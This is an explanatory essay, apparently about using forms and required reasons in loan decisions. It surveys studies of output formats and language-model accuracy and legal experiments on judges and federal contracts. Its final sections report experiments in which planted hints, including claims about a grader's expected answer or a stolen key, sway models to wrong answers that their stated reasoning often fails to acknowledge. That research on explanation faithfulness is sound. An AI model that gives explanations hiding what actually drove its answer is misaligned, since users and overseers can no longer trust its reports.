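Lee and colleagues found losses in all six open models they tested, but they also tested four closed models with hidden reasoning switched off. When software did not enforce the format, GPT-5 nano lost an average of 5.2 points across tasks and formats. Three newer models gained slightly, with Claude Haiku 4.5 up 1.2 points and Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano up 2.5 each. When software enforced JSON, these three still averaged 1.5 to 4.3 points above their free-form scores.

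GPT-5 nano and GPT-5.4 nano were each the smallest model of their generation, so size probably doesn't explain why only the older one lost accuracy. The difference may come from training. Under enforced XML, though, the newer model's math accuracy collapsed to 29.5 percent, while GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent with the same prompt. The newer model often stopped working on the problem and put a placeholder in the answer field, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained it to handle JSON schemas and that the skill didn't carry over to other grammars. If so, how much a format lowers accuracy depends partly on whether the developer trained the model on it, which a lender usually can't know without testing.

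The largest gains came on logic puzzles, where the model must work out from a set of clues who owns what. Formats raised GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy by 7 to 13 points without enforcement, and Grok 4.1 Fast's by 1 to 12. To rule out scoring errors, Lee and colleagues read 100 cases per model in which the formatted answer was right and the free-form answer wrong. In most of them, the free-form reasoning had led to the wrong person or object. The template seems to have made the models apply the clues more reliably.

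OLMo 3.1 32B gained mostly because a required reasoning field stopped it from guessing. In free form, 16 percent of its puzzle answers were guesses with no reasoning, and when those are excluded, three of its four gains disappear. As with Nemotron, the format changed how the model tackled the problem. SmolLM3 3B's gain means much less. It scored below chance on four-choice science questions in free form, and a format that allowed only valid answer letters improved its guesses but not its reasoning.

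The same schema can help with one subject and hurt with another. *Capacity, Not Format* tested a schema that made the model analyse each option in multiple-choice questions. The schema raised Haiku 4.5's score by 15 points in law but lowered it by 13 in physics, where each step builds on the one before. The test had only 100 questions per subject and a single run, so the exact figures could easily change. Weighing Velez's income, debts and payment history one by one is more like answering the law questions, so a form that lists these factors might help.

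### Two results for Claude Haiku 4.5

Lee and colleagues found that JSON cost Haiku 4.5 nothing on competition math, while *Capacity, Not Format* reports a loss of 36 points. The tests differed in the difficulty of the problems, the number of fields, the length of the schema and the limit on output tokens. Further runs in *Capacity, Not Format* help to separate these factors:

| Study | Problems | Schema | Token limit | Free form | JSON |
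|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 500, mixed difficulty | 2 fields | 8,192 | 91.8 | 92.9 |
| *Capacity, Not Format* | 100, hardest level | 2 fields | 2,048 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| *Capacity, Not Format* | 100, hardest level | 25 kinds of entry | 2,048 | 88.7 | 52.5 |
| *Capacity, Not Format* | 100, hardest level | 25 kinds of entry | 8,192 | 88.7 | 84.0 |

Difficulty alone can't explain the conflict. Even on the hardest problems, and with the lower token limit, Haiku did slightly better with a two-field schema than in free form. The instructions for that schema were 117 characters long, compared with 1,774 for the long schema. The long schema required entries such as the type of question, its likely difficulty, common mistakes to avoid and a second way to check the answer. Seven of its 25 fields had to be repeated for every step of the solution.

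The long schema lowered Haiku's score mainly by making answers too long for the lower limit. That limit cut off 49 answers, 45 of which were wrong. Haiku got about 47 wrong in total, so nearly all its errors were unfinished answers. The small loss that remained under the higher limit may have little to do with JSON, because the prose control also lowered Haiku's score, by 8 points, although that control was run under the lower limit.

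The two studies therefore agree about Haiku when the schema is short. With Haiku, a lender could avoid most of the loss by cutting fields or by allowing longer answers. With the weaker GPT-4o-mini, only cutting fields helped.

A schema can also hurt performance if it covers too much of the output. *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition* (2026) tested models on finding and labeling medical terms in clinical text. For seven models, enforcing a JSON schema changed the score by at most 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two reasoning models did much worse when the schema covered their entire response, including the reasoning, and one of them found no correct terms. Both improved when the schema applied only to the final answer, though they also had extra tokens for it.

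### Harder problems and newer models

The closed models Lee and colleagues tested may have done well because the problems were too easy for them. *Capacity, Not Format* raises this objection and tests it with Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition for strong high-school students. Opus solved 128 (96.2 percent) in free form and 121 (91.0 percent) in JSON.

The whole loss is seven problems, since Opus solved ten only in free form and three only in JSON. If the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 9 times in 100. The split on 198 graduate-level science questions was 17 to 9, which is even weaker evidence. Pooling the two tests lowers the probability to 2.4 in 100, but *Capacity, Not Format* describes this analysis as exploratory and chosen after the fact. Adding a third test, on which Opus got only 29 percent right in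 free form and the split was 41 to 40, raises the probability to 17 in 100. *Capacity, Not Format* argues that the harm from a format can't show up on problems that are far too hard for the model. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

These results are a reason to doubt that the strongest models are immune to format effects, but they are too weak to establish a loss. The study's JSON condition used the long schema, and the study reports no two-field run for Opus. Even if the five-point loss is real, it is evidence against long schemas more than against the view that a well-designed format does little harm.

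Neither Lee and colleagues nor *Capacity, Not Format* tested a model released after mid-2026. Two studies from late 2026, which had other aims, add some evidence on recent models. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro made 1,080 decisions about people's preferences and constraints. It got 95.5 percent right under the original instructions and 98.3 percent under instructions that explicitly required JSON. The improvement came from matching tasks, where the number of correct decisions rose from 231 to 264 out of 270. In each of the other three types of task, the number changed by at most one.

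*Prove What You Can* (2026) used an elaborate schema for logic problems, on models including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3. Each goal, derivation and verdict began with a free-text reasoning field. Accuracy was within 0.1 points of ordinary chain-of-thought prompting on one dataset and 0.4 to 1.4 points higher on the others. The chain-of-thought answers also followed a two-field format, so this compares a long schema with a short one. The result suggests that a long schema need not reduce accuracy if it lets the model reason before committing to each part.

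### Effects that accuracy can hide

Even a format that doesn't reduce accuracy may leave a lender with many wrong forms. In Li's test, GPT-OSS 120B produced valid JSON for all 300 restaurant orders, whether or not software enforced the schema, but it got only 83 percent of the orders right without enforcement and 81 percent with it, a difference well within chance. Another model, Qwen3-30B, accepted an order for fries with cheese sauce from a customer who had ruled out dairy. Li had no free-text condition, so the format may not have caused these errors, but, as with Ray's calendar entries, checking that the output was valid would not have caught them.

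Formats can also change which answer a model gives when several are equally good. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) repeated a test in which models answer requests such as "Name a tree", but asked for the reply in a structured format. The answers became more alike, and their average surprisal, a measure of how unusual an answer is among the models, fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits. Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when tested individually, but all six moved toward the most common answer. An accuracy test would miss this, since no answer was wrong. Velez's file supports several reasons for refusal, and if the same effect occurred on a loan form, the model might tick the most common reason more often, regardless of which reason had weighed most in the decision.

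## The view that having to give reasons improves decisions

Many lawyers and judges expect people to make better decisions when they have to explain them, while researchers who test output formats mostly look for harm. The evidence for a benefit comes from US government contracting officers and from judges in China and Sweden, not from language models.

### The legal argument

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer argued in "Giving Reasons" (1995) that anyone who gives a reason commits herself to a rule broader than the decision itself. Suppose a loan officer refuses Maria Velez and writes that five months in a job is too short. The next applicant has also been in his job for five months, but he plays golf with the branch manager. The officer must refuse him too, find a relevant difference, or admit that she had some other reason for refusing Velez. If she had written only "refused", she could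 decide his application however she liked.

This commitment has a drawback, because the officer may not yet know whether she wants to apply the rule to people she hasn't met. It also depends on remembering earlier reasons. A language model that handles each application separately has no record of the reasons it gave before, so those reasons can't constrain its later decisions unless the lender includes them in the prompt.

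Lon Fuller, another legal theorist, made a different argument in 1941 about formalities in contract law, such as wax seals. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) explains that Fuller thought formalities have a "cautionary function", meaning they make people stop and think before they bind themselves. Using a seal takes some effort and marks the act as serious, even though it doesn't change what is promised.

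If Fuller was right, form alone can affect a decision. Liu tested this in experiments with 184 Chinese judges, who decided cases in which sympathy conflicted with the law. In one experiment, some judges read legal arguments written in a more formal style. In another, some judges first had to define a difficult legal term that had nothing to do with the case. Both times, the judges in the more formal condition decided less impulsively. The second experiment depends on priming, the idea that an unrelated task can put people in a certain frame of mind. Many priming results in psychology have failed to replicate, so this one should be repeated before anyone relies on it.

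Judges usually say that writing opinions improves their decisions. They say an opinion "won't write" when they find they can't justify its conclusion on paper. Richard Posner, then a US appellate judge, wrote in 1995 that an argument can seem convincing until the judge writes it out and wonders how readers will react. Patricia Wald, another appellate judge, wrote in the same year that judges sometimes change their rationale, or even the result, halfway through an opinion. Charles Merrill had earlier said that writing can reveal misconceptions and oversights. These judges are describing their own work from experience, but they may remember the opinions that changed their minds better than the many that didn't.

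Lawyers also recognize some drawbacks to giving reasons. Liu cites a 2015 article by Mathilde Cohen on when judges have reasons not to give reasons. The dangers include insincere opinions, as well as criticism and distrust of the courts. *Within the Sound of Silence*, an article prompted by the US Supreme Court's growing use of unexplained orders, likewise argues that giving reasons can conflict with other values of the legal process.

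### Three ways the duty could work

Having to give reasons could change decisions by making people deliberate. The loan officer starts to write, notices that Velez missed only two payments, and reconsiders. This should happen even if nobody reads the form.

A requirement to give reasons could also work through fear of review. If the officer expects a manager or a court to read her reasons, she may decide differently to avoid criticism or a reversal. The effect then depends on who reads the reasons and what they can do if the reasons are bad.

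Or the officer may avoid decisions that are hard to justify. If the lender demands written evidence for a refusal but not for a loan, an officer in doubt can save herself work by granting the loan. This can happen without her thinking any harder about Velez or anyone rejecting a bad explanation. Avoidance pushes decisions toward whatever is easiest to explain, whereas deliberation could move them either way.

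The evidence on review is mixed. Stiglitz (2021), in *Empty Reasons?*, describes an earlier laboratory game in which people who had to explain how they divided some money gave more of it to their partner, especially if they expected someone to review the explanation. But Liu found no measurable difference when some judges were told that law students would discuss their decisions without knowing who had made them. Judges have little to fear from such a discussion, so this result is only weak evidence about the effect of review by a higher court.

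### A new rule for federal contracts

Courts and agencies give reasons for nearly all their important decisions, so researchers rarely get to compare similar decisions with and without stated reasons. Stiglitz found an opportunity to do so in US government purchasing.

Since 1984, federal agencies have had to publish a justification to award most types of contract without competition. Contracts in the 8(a) program, which supports small firms with socially and economically disadvantaged owners, were exempt. Congress ended the exemption for 8(a) contracts worth more than $20 million, apparently because of concerns about the program's growth and possible corruption. The new rule took effect on March 16, 2011.

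The rule set a format for the justification. An agency had to describe its needs, name the legal exemption it was using, and state that an award without competition was in its best interest and that the price would be fair and reasonable. A designated official had to approve the justification, and the agency had to publish it. One justification under the similar general rule, for an office lease at JFK airport, was about five pages long.

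The reform didn't change when agencies could award contracts without competition. For contracts above $4 million ($6.5 million in manufacturing), agencies already had to hold a competition among firms owned by individuals, unless they could not reasonably expect two eligible firms to bid at a fair price. Firms owned by Native American tribes or Alaska Native corporations could receive contracts of any size without competition. The reform only required agencies to justify such awards and obtain approval.

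Stiglitz analyzed about 2,460 new contracts above those minimum values, from January 2007 to September 2015. The main method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes in the share of contracts that agencies opened to competition:

effect = (large, after − large, before) − (small, after − small, before)

Large contracts are those above $20 million. The rule didn't cover small contracts, so they show what would have happened to the large ones without it, provided that both would otherwise have followed the same trend. The basic comparison shows a rise in competition of 25 percentage points. Adjusting for the year and the agency raises the estimate to 35 points, with a standard error of 10. Also adjusting for the location of the work and some characteristics of the firms lowers it to 31.

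To check the assumption about trends, Stiglitz included an imaginary reform one year before the real one. If competition for large contracts had already been rising faster, the imaginary reform would have appeared to work too. Its estimated effect was between 0 and 7 points and was never statistically significant.

Stiglitz also used a regression discontinuity design, which tests for a jump at the threshold. Stiglitz fitted one line to the contracts below $20 million and another to those above it, giving more weight to contracts closer to the threshold, and measured the gap between the lines at that point. After the reform, contracts just above the threshold were about 50 percentage points more likely to go to competition. The estimate stayed near 50 whether the analysis included contracts within $4 million of the threshold or within $13.5 million. Before the reform, the gap was generally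 small and not statistically significant.

Stiglitz therefore estimates that awards without competition fell by 35 to 50 points. Even the lower figure is a very large effect for a rule that did not change the legal standard.

### Fewer contracts, and different winners

The number of large contracts also fell relative to small ones, by 0.78 on a logarithmic scale, or about 54 percent. Some of the missing contracts may have been favors that nobody could defend in public, and others may have been useful projects that weren't worth the paperwork, but Stiglitz can't distinguish between the two.

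The drop makes the main result harder to interpret. If an agency awards 60 of its 100 large contracts by competition and then gives up 30 of the other 40, the share awarded by competition rises from 60 to 86 percent, although the number of competitions stays the same. Both methods measure this share, so some of the 35 to 50 points may come from contracts that agencies stopped awarding, or made smaller, rather than from contracts that they opened to other bidders.

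Officials could have avoided the rule by, for example, setting a contract at $19.9 million. An unusual number of contracts did fall just below $20 million, but this bunching was greater before the reform than after it. In a standard test, the log number of contracts dropped at the threshold by 0.98 before the reform, which was significant, and by 0.46 afterwards, which was not. The later figure still means 37 percent fewer contracts just above the threshold than just below it. Stiglitz concludes that the new rule probably didn't cause the bunching. Other rules already applied at that amount. The Defense Department, for instance, had to notify congressional committees before it made certain awards above $20 million.

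Leaving out all contracts within $1 million of the threshold hardly changes the difference-in-differences estimates, so small adjustments in price can't explain them. But neither check would detect an agency that split a $30 million project into two $15 million contracts, and such splitting would also add to the fall in large contracts.

The reform also changed who received the contracts. The share of large awards that went to tribal firms fell by 35 percentage points relative to small awards. The share that went to firms with addresses in Washington, Maryland or Virginia rose by 21 points, although the work did not shift significantly toward the area. Stiglitz suggests that firms near the capital have better access to lawyers who know the procedures. This is plausible, but the estimated rise is only 1 point without adjustments for year and agency. Tribal firms may have lost the most because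 they had received the most contracts that agencies couldn't justify, or because agencies could previously choose them without competition.

Of the three mechanisms, avoidance fits these results best. An agency that held a competition didn't have to explain anything, so officials could avoid the new requirement by doing what Congress wanted. Much of the effect thus comes from officials choosing competition over writing a justification. Fear of review may have contributed, since each justification needed an official's approval and anyone could read it online. The study can't separate the effect of writing reasons from the effect of having to get them approved.

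US credit law has a similar imbalance, because a lender must give an applicant reasons for refusing a loan but not for approving one. Ticking a few boxes on a refusal notice is much less work than writing five pages, though, so the requirement probably gives a loan officer little incentive to approve Velez.

### Judges and a defendant they dislike

In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, Liu (2018) tested deliberation more directly by asking whether Chinese judges who write reasons first are less influenced by dislike for a defendant. An earlier version, in Liu's dissertation, gives detailed results for 145 judges from Zhejiang province.

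The judges read about a case in which robbers smashed the windows of a woman's car, took a handbag containing 80,360 yuan and fled on a motorcycle. She chased them in the car and ran into them, killing one. The judges had to decide whether she had acted in legitimate self-defense or had gone too far, which would make her guilty of manslaughter, and then choose a sentence. Some judges also read that she was a government official and that the money was a bribe she had solicited the same day. A separate trial would deal with the bribe, so it should not have affected their decisions.

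Some judges went straight to the decision. Others first had to write down what might justify an acquittal and what might justify a conviction. The rest had to wait one minute, during which they could reread the case. These are the average sentences in years:

| Procedure | Bribe mentioned | Bribe not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Decide directly | 2.04 | 0.74 |
| Write reasons first | 0.96 | 0.62 |
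| Wait one minute first | 0.98 | 0.65 |

Mentioning the bribe added about 1.3 years when judges decided directly and about 0.3 years under the other two procedures. Almost all of the change came from judges who knew about the bribe, as one would expect if writing reduced the effect of dislike.

The groups were small, however, with 20 to 27 judges each. The reduction from writing reasons was significant only at the 10 percent level, and the reduction from waiting narrowly missed that level. The results for verdicts were less clear than those for sentences. The bribe raised the conviction rate by 15 percentage points among judges who decided directly and by 14 among those who waited, and lowered it by 3 among those who wrote reasons, but none of these differences was significant.

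Writing reasons might also have made judges ignore facts they should have considered. Liu checked this with a placebo study, in which the same judges sentenced a waiter who had stolen 23,172 yuan while his employer owed him three months' pay. Some judges also read that he had recently left prison after an earlier theft, which calls for a longer sentence under Chinese law. Reading this added about a year to the sentence both when judges decided directly and when they wrote reasons, and 0.85 years when they waited. The judges who wrote reasons therefore still considered a fact they were legally required to consider.

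The comparison is flawed because the writing tasks differed. In the robbery case, judges wrote reasons for both verdicts, while in the theft case they explained why the sentence they were about to give was appropriate. A one-sided explanation like that might not have reduced bias in the robbery case. The one-minute wait was the same in both cases and produced the same pattern, which supports Liu's conclusion about deliberation but not about writing.

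The difference between the tasks matters for the loan form, because an officer gives up to four reasons and then a decision, and one who already wants to refuse Velez can list only reasons to refuse. Experiments that Liu cites also support arguing both sides. In one, car experts who discussed opposing reasons were less influenced by an initial figure when they estimated a car's price. On a form closer to the one in the robbery case, the officer would give the best reasons to grant the loan and the best reasons to refuse it.

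The judges may have needed only more time. Those who decided directly took 206 seconds on average, those who had to wait took 284, and those who wrote reasons took 322. If waiting reduces bias as much as writing reasons does, a lender could make its officers wait instead. Waiting wouldn't help a language model, which can't use a pause to think.

Liu also asked the judges how confident they were. In the robbery case, average confidence was 72 percent among those who decided directly, 64 percent among those who wrote reasons, and 66 percent among those who had to wait. Confidence did not fall in the theft case. Liu takes this as a sign that judges in the robbery case had come to doubt their first reaction. That would fit the stories about opinions that "won't write", but the evidence is indirect, since nobody recorded what the judges thought at first.

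The published article adds an experiment on judges who delegate the writing, as many do to law clerks. Liu found that delegation reinforced their biases. Posner had similarly warned that judges who don't write lose a link with unconscious thought that writing creates. A lender may therefore lose the benefit of requiring an explanation if an officer decides about Velez and a model then writes the explanation.

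It is less certain how much bias giving reasons could remove in real courts. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges realistic materials on a car accident and 50 minutes to decide the case. They found no evidence that legally irrelevant sympathies affected the decisions. A study of that size could miss a modest effect, but judges with that much material and time may already deliberate enough.

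### A weaker result from Sweden

Zenker, Dahlman and colleagues (2018), in *Reasons Pro et Contra as a Debiasing Technique in Legal Contexts*, tried a similar method on a larger group. They sent questionnaires to judges at Sweden's municipal courts and got answers from 239 professional judges and 372 lay judges, ordinary citizens who help decide cases. The questionnaire described a witness to an assault who had recently served two years in prison for illegal possession of weapons and arms trafficking. The judges had to say how much this conviction counted against his credibility: not at all, somewhat, clearly or strongly. In half of the questionnaires, they first had to give reasons why it would matter and reasons why it wouldn't.

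Among professional judges, 79 percent of those who wrote reasons said the conviction was irrelevant, compared with 76 percent of those who did not. Seven of the 143 judges who gave no reasons chose "clearly" or "strongly", and none of the 96 who gave reasons did. Using a statistical model, Zenker and colleagues estimated an 87 percent probability that the judges who gave reasons gave the conviction less weight, which they call weak evidence. For lay judges the probability was 38 percent, so giving reasons may have slightly increased the weight they gave the conviction.

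The professional judges had little bias to correct, so a large effect was hardly possible. Fewer of them returned the longer questionnaire, and Zenker and colleagues excluded anyone in that group who left the reasons blank. The judges who wrote reasons may have been more careful, or less busy, than the rest, which could easily account for a difference of three points.

The study also had no correct answer to compare the judges' decisions with. Zenker and colleagues expected that giving reasons would make judges put less weight on the conviction, and they treated a reduction as the removal of bias. But a conviction for arms trafficking might be evidence about a witness's honesty. If it is, the judges who dismissed it after writing their reasons made a worse decision.

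### Following the rule and deciding well

The same difficulty arises in decisions closer to the law. In *Law, Justice and Reason‐Giving*, Katz and Zamir (2025) study "hard cases", in which the formal rule supports one result and fairness in the particular case supports another. They note that earlier experiments had examined whether giving reasons protects judges from bias, but not whether it makes them less willing to depart from a rule in such cases. They designed four preregistered experiments to test this.

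Katz and Zamir also included precedents. In some experiments, participants learned that a court had departed from the rule in a hard case, then decided an easy one, where the rule and fairness agree. In others, the court had followed the rule in an easy case and participants decided a hard one. These experiments bear on Schauer's argument about commitment. A judge who excuses one sympathetic debtor because of "hardship" may find that the reason covers many others, and a judge who foresees this may refuse to excuse the first. Whether that refusal is an improvement depends on how good the rule is.

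In one of Liu's cases, a poor man was taking his pregnant wife to the hospital by motorcycle when he hit someone, who spent 56 days in the hospital. The law required him to pay more compensation than he could easily afford. Judges who wrote their reasons before the verdict followed the law more closely than those who wrote them afterwards. Liu regards this as a success for deliberation over sympathy. Someone who thinks courts should consider what a defendant can pay would say that the requirement to write reasons first made the judges harsher.

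In the contracting study, Stiglitz measures whether agencies provided the increased competition Congress wanted for large contracts, not whether the government paid less or got better work. The 8(a) program also exists to help disadvantaged firms, and tribal firms lost a large part of their share. Stiglitz suggests that a duty to give reasons could include such goals too. An agency might then have to explain how an award affects tribal firms, as well as why it held no competition.

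A lender's list of reasons can determine which goal counts. Suppose Velez missed her two payments because she was between jobs, and has paid on time ever since. Because the sample notice is meant to explain refusals, it has entries for missed payments and a short time in a job, but none for a problem the applicant has since overcome. If the lender builds its form from the same list, an officer who must choose her reasons before deciding will find it easier to justify refusing the loan than granting it, even if Velez is likely to repay.

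## The view that required reasons are written to fit the decision

Sceptics think that people usually decide first and pick acceptable reasons afterwards. Maria Velez's completed form would look the same either way.

*The Judgment Intuitive* (Hutcheson, 1929) is the classic statement of this view. Hutcheson, a US federal judge in Texas, described how he decided cases after eleven years on the bench. He settled easy cases by rule of thumb. In hard ones he studied all the material, thought it over and waited for a hunch, an "intuitive flash of understanding". He wrote the opinion, which he called the "apologia" for the decision, only after the hunch came. In one patent case, the two sides disagreed about whether a device was a real invention or a small mechanical improvement. Hutcheson had a hunch that it was an invention, then wrote an opinion with enough legal argument to satisfy the lawyer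 who had no patience with hunches.

Hutcheson believed that good judges had to feel their way through close cases, and that a trial gives a judge more to go on than the bare facts. He had also known judges who made sound decisions, though higher courts hardly ever affirmed them for the reasons the judges gave. He considered a bad explanation only weak evidence that the decision was bad.

Hutcheson was one of the legal realists, who thought that legal rules explain much less of what judges do than judges' written opinions suggest. Jerome Frank, another realist, wrote in 1930 that Hutcheson had given "an approximately correct description of how all judges do their thinking" (quoted in Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, *Blinking on the Bench*, 2007).

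### What experiments can test

The sceptics' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. In a hard case, the judge reaches a result by intuition before working out the legal reasons for it.
2. The judge then looks for legal reasons that support the result.
3. In almost every hard case, the law offers acceptable reasons for either result.
4. A duty to give reasons therefore changes the opinion but not the result.

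Researchers can't observe a judge's intuition, so they test the first premise indirectly. If intuition decides cases, legally irrelevant facts should sometimes change the result. Finding such an effect supports the premise but doesn't prove it, because an irrelevant fact could also sway a judge who reasons slowly and carefully.

Researchers can test the second premise more easily, by varying a fact and checking whether the judges' reasons mention it. They could test the third by assigning each judge a result at random and counting how many fail to write a passable opinion for it.

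Testing the sceptics' conclusion requires comparing decisions made with and without the requirement. Liu made this comparison with a robbery case and Stiglitz with federal contracts, and both results count against the sceptics. Most of the sceptics' evidence concerns the first two premises.

### A war-crimes appeal

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, Than We Thought*, gave 32 US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers made up the lawyers' written arguments, which dealt with a single question of law. They varied both the defendant and the precedent, an earlier decision that weakly supported one side or the other. According to a summary in MindBlog's *Decision-making* (2017), the two defendants differed in nationality, biography and attitude, none of which mattered legally.

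The share of judges who upheld the conviction differed by 45 percentage points between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors predicted in a survey that the precedent would have the larger effect. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent, other legal points and policy, but none mentioned the defendant's characteristics.

If the groups were equal in size, 16 judges decided each defendant's case, and the 45-point gap is a difference of about seven judges. A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in 100, but with groups this small the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The experiment could also have been too small to detect a modest effect of the precedent.

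Spamann and Klöhn varied only the precedent and the defendant, and every judge had to write reasons. Their experiment therefore tests whether the stated reasons were accurate, and the reasons clearly left out something that had affected the decisions. It can't show whether the requirement made any difference, because no group decided the appeal without giving reasons. Judges who only had to vote might have treated the two defendants even more unequally.

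### Reasons that match the local rules

*Precedent and Chinese Judges* (Liu, Klöhn and Spamann, 2019) used a similar design with 48 judges in Zhejiang province. The defendant was a general whose government had supplied men and weapons to an army that committed war crimes. The judges had to decide whether he was guilty of aiding those crimes even if he had not directed his help specifically at them.

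Each judge received one of three precedents. Sixty percent of the judges overturned the general's conviction when the precedent strongly favored him, but fewer than 20 percent did when it weakly favored or weakly disfavored him. The software tracked what the judges read, and they spent 13 percent of their time on the precedent and 4 percent on the statute. Yet only 29 percent of the judges mentioned the precedent in their reasons.

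Chinese judges have good reason to leave precedents out, because the Supreme People's Court forbids courts from citing earlier decisions as the basis for a judgment. Liu and colleagues know of no Chinese court that mentions them, apart from a small number of official "Guiding Cases". In both countries, the judges gave the kind of reasons that their legal system accepts. The American judges wrote about a precedent that had no detectable effect on them, while most of the Chinese judges did not mention one that did.

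This contrast is probably the best evidence for the second premise, although the two experiments are small and the Chinese judges had a stronger precedent to consider. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) provides more direct evidence. In its experiments, facts outside the law again influenced Chinese judges, who could then use a range of legal techniques to justify the biased result.

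Larger studies make the effects of both precedent and sympathy look less certain. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann et al. (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges in seven countries, including China and the United States. Across all the judges, precedent had a barely detectable effect, and the estimated effect of irrelevant facts about the defendant was larger. The Chinese figure may therefore be partly due to chance. Klerman and Spamann found no sign of sympathy among 61 federal judges deciding a car-accident case, and at best weak evidence that the law affected their decisions. Bias toward a defendant seems to depend on the case, so 45 points can't be assumed to be typical.

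### Explanations that people believe

These judges may have been sincere. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a study in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their behavior, so they name a cause that seems plausible.

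In 2004 Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley showed how people can use real qualifications to justify a biased choice. Students chose between a man and a woman for a job at a construction company. One applicant had more education and the other had more experience. The students tended to choose the man whichever advantage he had, and they gave education more weight when he was the more educated applicant.

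A lender would struggle to catch this from a single form. Suppose the officer refuses Velez because she has not been in her job long, then cites low debts to approve a man who started his job just as recently. Each form is reasonable by itself. The bias appears only when someone compares many forms and finds that the weight officers give to job tenure depends on who is applying.

### Can a language model explain its own answer?

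Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, makes a similar argument about language models. When a user asks why a model gave an answer, the model predicts the explanation token by token, as it did the answer. It doesn't look up the weights or internal activity that produced the answer. Sarkar concludes that such explanations are ordinary output, with no special authority on what caused the answer.

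The argument shows that explanations aren't guaranteed to be accurate, but it doesn't show that they are usually wrong. A lender who can't observe her own neurons may still correctly say that she refused a loan because the applicant had missed payments. Experiments are needed to find out how often models' stated reasons are inaccurate. Sarkar also accepts that asking for an explanation in the same prompt can change the answer, an effect that sceptics about reason-giving doubt.

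Researchers can't assume that models share judges' biases. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to federal judges. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but a sympathetic portrait of the defendant did not. Posner and Saran could not prompt the model to decide more like the judges. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) compares 91 law students with 31 judges and reports that the students also followed the law and not their sympathies. Researchers therefore usually plant an improper influence that they know will work when they test whether a model reports one.

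### Planting a hint

The method goes back to 2023, when Miles Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts. Some prompts included worked examples whose correct answer was always (A), and others suggested that a particular answer was right. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that the cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention the cues in their explanations.

The models of 2023 reasoned step by step mainly when a prompt told them to. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before they answer. Young cites a 2025 experiment by Chen and colleagues that found only a partial improvement in how complete these models' explanations were. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

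Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Every hint pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint rather than just mentioning it.

The results for five hints appear below. The middle column follows from Young's counts of switched answers, with 5,976 attempts per hint.

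| Hint | Switched to the hinted answer (%) | Switches where the reasoning acknowledged the hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Someone got the answer from the key without authorization | 54 | 79 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 47 | 78 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 34 | 54 |
| A data tag gives this as the answer | 26 | 70 |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 11 | 36 |

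Across all five hints, the models acknowledged the influence in 70 percent of the switches. They acknowledged it most often when the hint involved cheating or the grader, and least often when it appealed to an expert's opinion or to their own consistency. This matters for lending, where a note from a respected colleague is a more likely influence than stolen answers.

Models also differed widely in how often they acknowledged hints. Seed-1.6-Flash did so in 40 percent of its switches and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 90 percent. Size explained little of this difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56 and 81 percent. The share of attempts in which a hint swayed the model also varied, from 20 percent for MiniMax-M2.5 to 45 percent for Qwen3.5-27B.

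### How far to trust the percentages

These rates are uncertain because they depend on the test and on how acknowledgment is judged. A combination of keyword search and model judges classed 97 percent of the switches after the professor hint as acknowledged, while Claude Sonnet 4 classed 54 percent that way. So the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for their answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75 percent in Young's test and 39 percent in the 2025 experiment. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as an acknowledgment.

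Some switches may also have had nothing to do with the hint. Young's sixth cue added no text and only moved the target answer to position A. Models switched to the target in 186 attempts, or 3 percent. If about that many answers would have changed to the target anyway, chance would account for more than a quarter of the 650 switches after the hint about an earlier conversation. In those cases, an explanation that didn't mention the hint would be accurate.

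A keyword search found references to the hints in about 88 percent of the chains of thought but only 29 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young suggests that models suppress the information. A simpler explanation is that many final answers may have been too short to mention the hints, because the prompt included an instruction to select one answer but no request for an explanation. Either way, a lender that reads only the final answer would miss most of the evidence.

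*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a lower figure. Mehta tested 11 models in December 2025. With ordinary instructions to think step by step, the models mentioned hints in 20.7 percent of trials. GPT-5.2 mentioned them in 2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 49 percent. Mehta concludes that about four in five influences go unreported.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the 20.7 percent includes trials in which the model ignored the hint. In one example, a tag marked "General Development Plan" as the verified meaning of GDP. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered "Gross Domestic Product" and didn't mention the tag, which hadn't influenced its answer. Mehta's counts imply that, when models weren't told to report hints, they followed one without mentioning it in about 10 percent of all trials. This is a real problem, but the rate is much lower than four in five.

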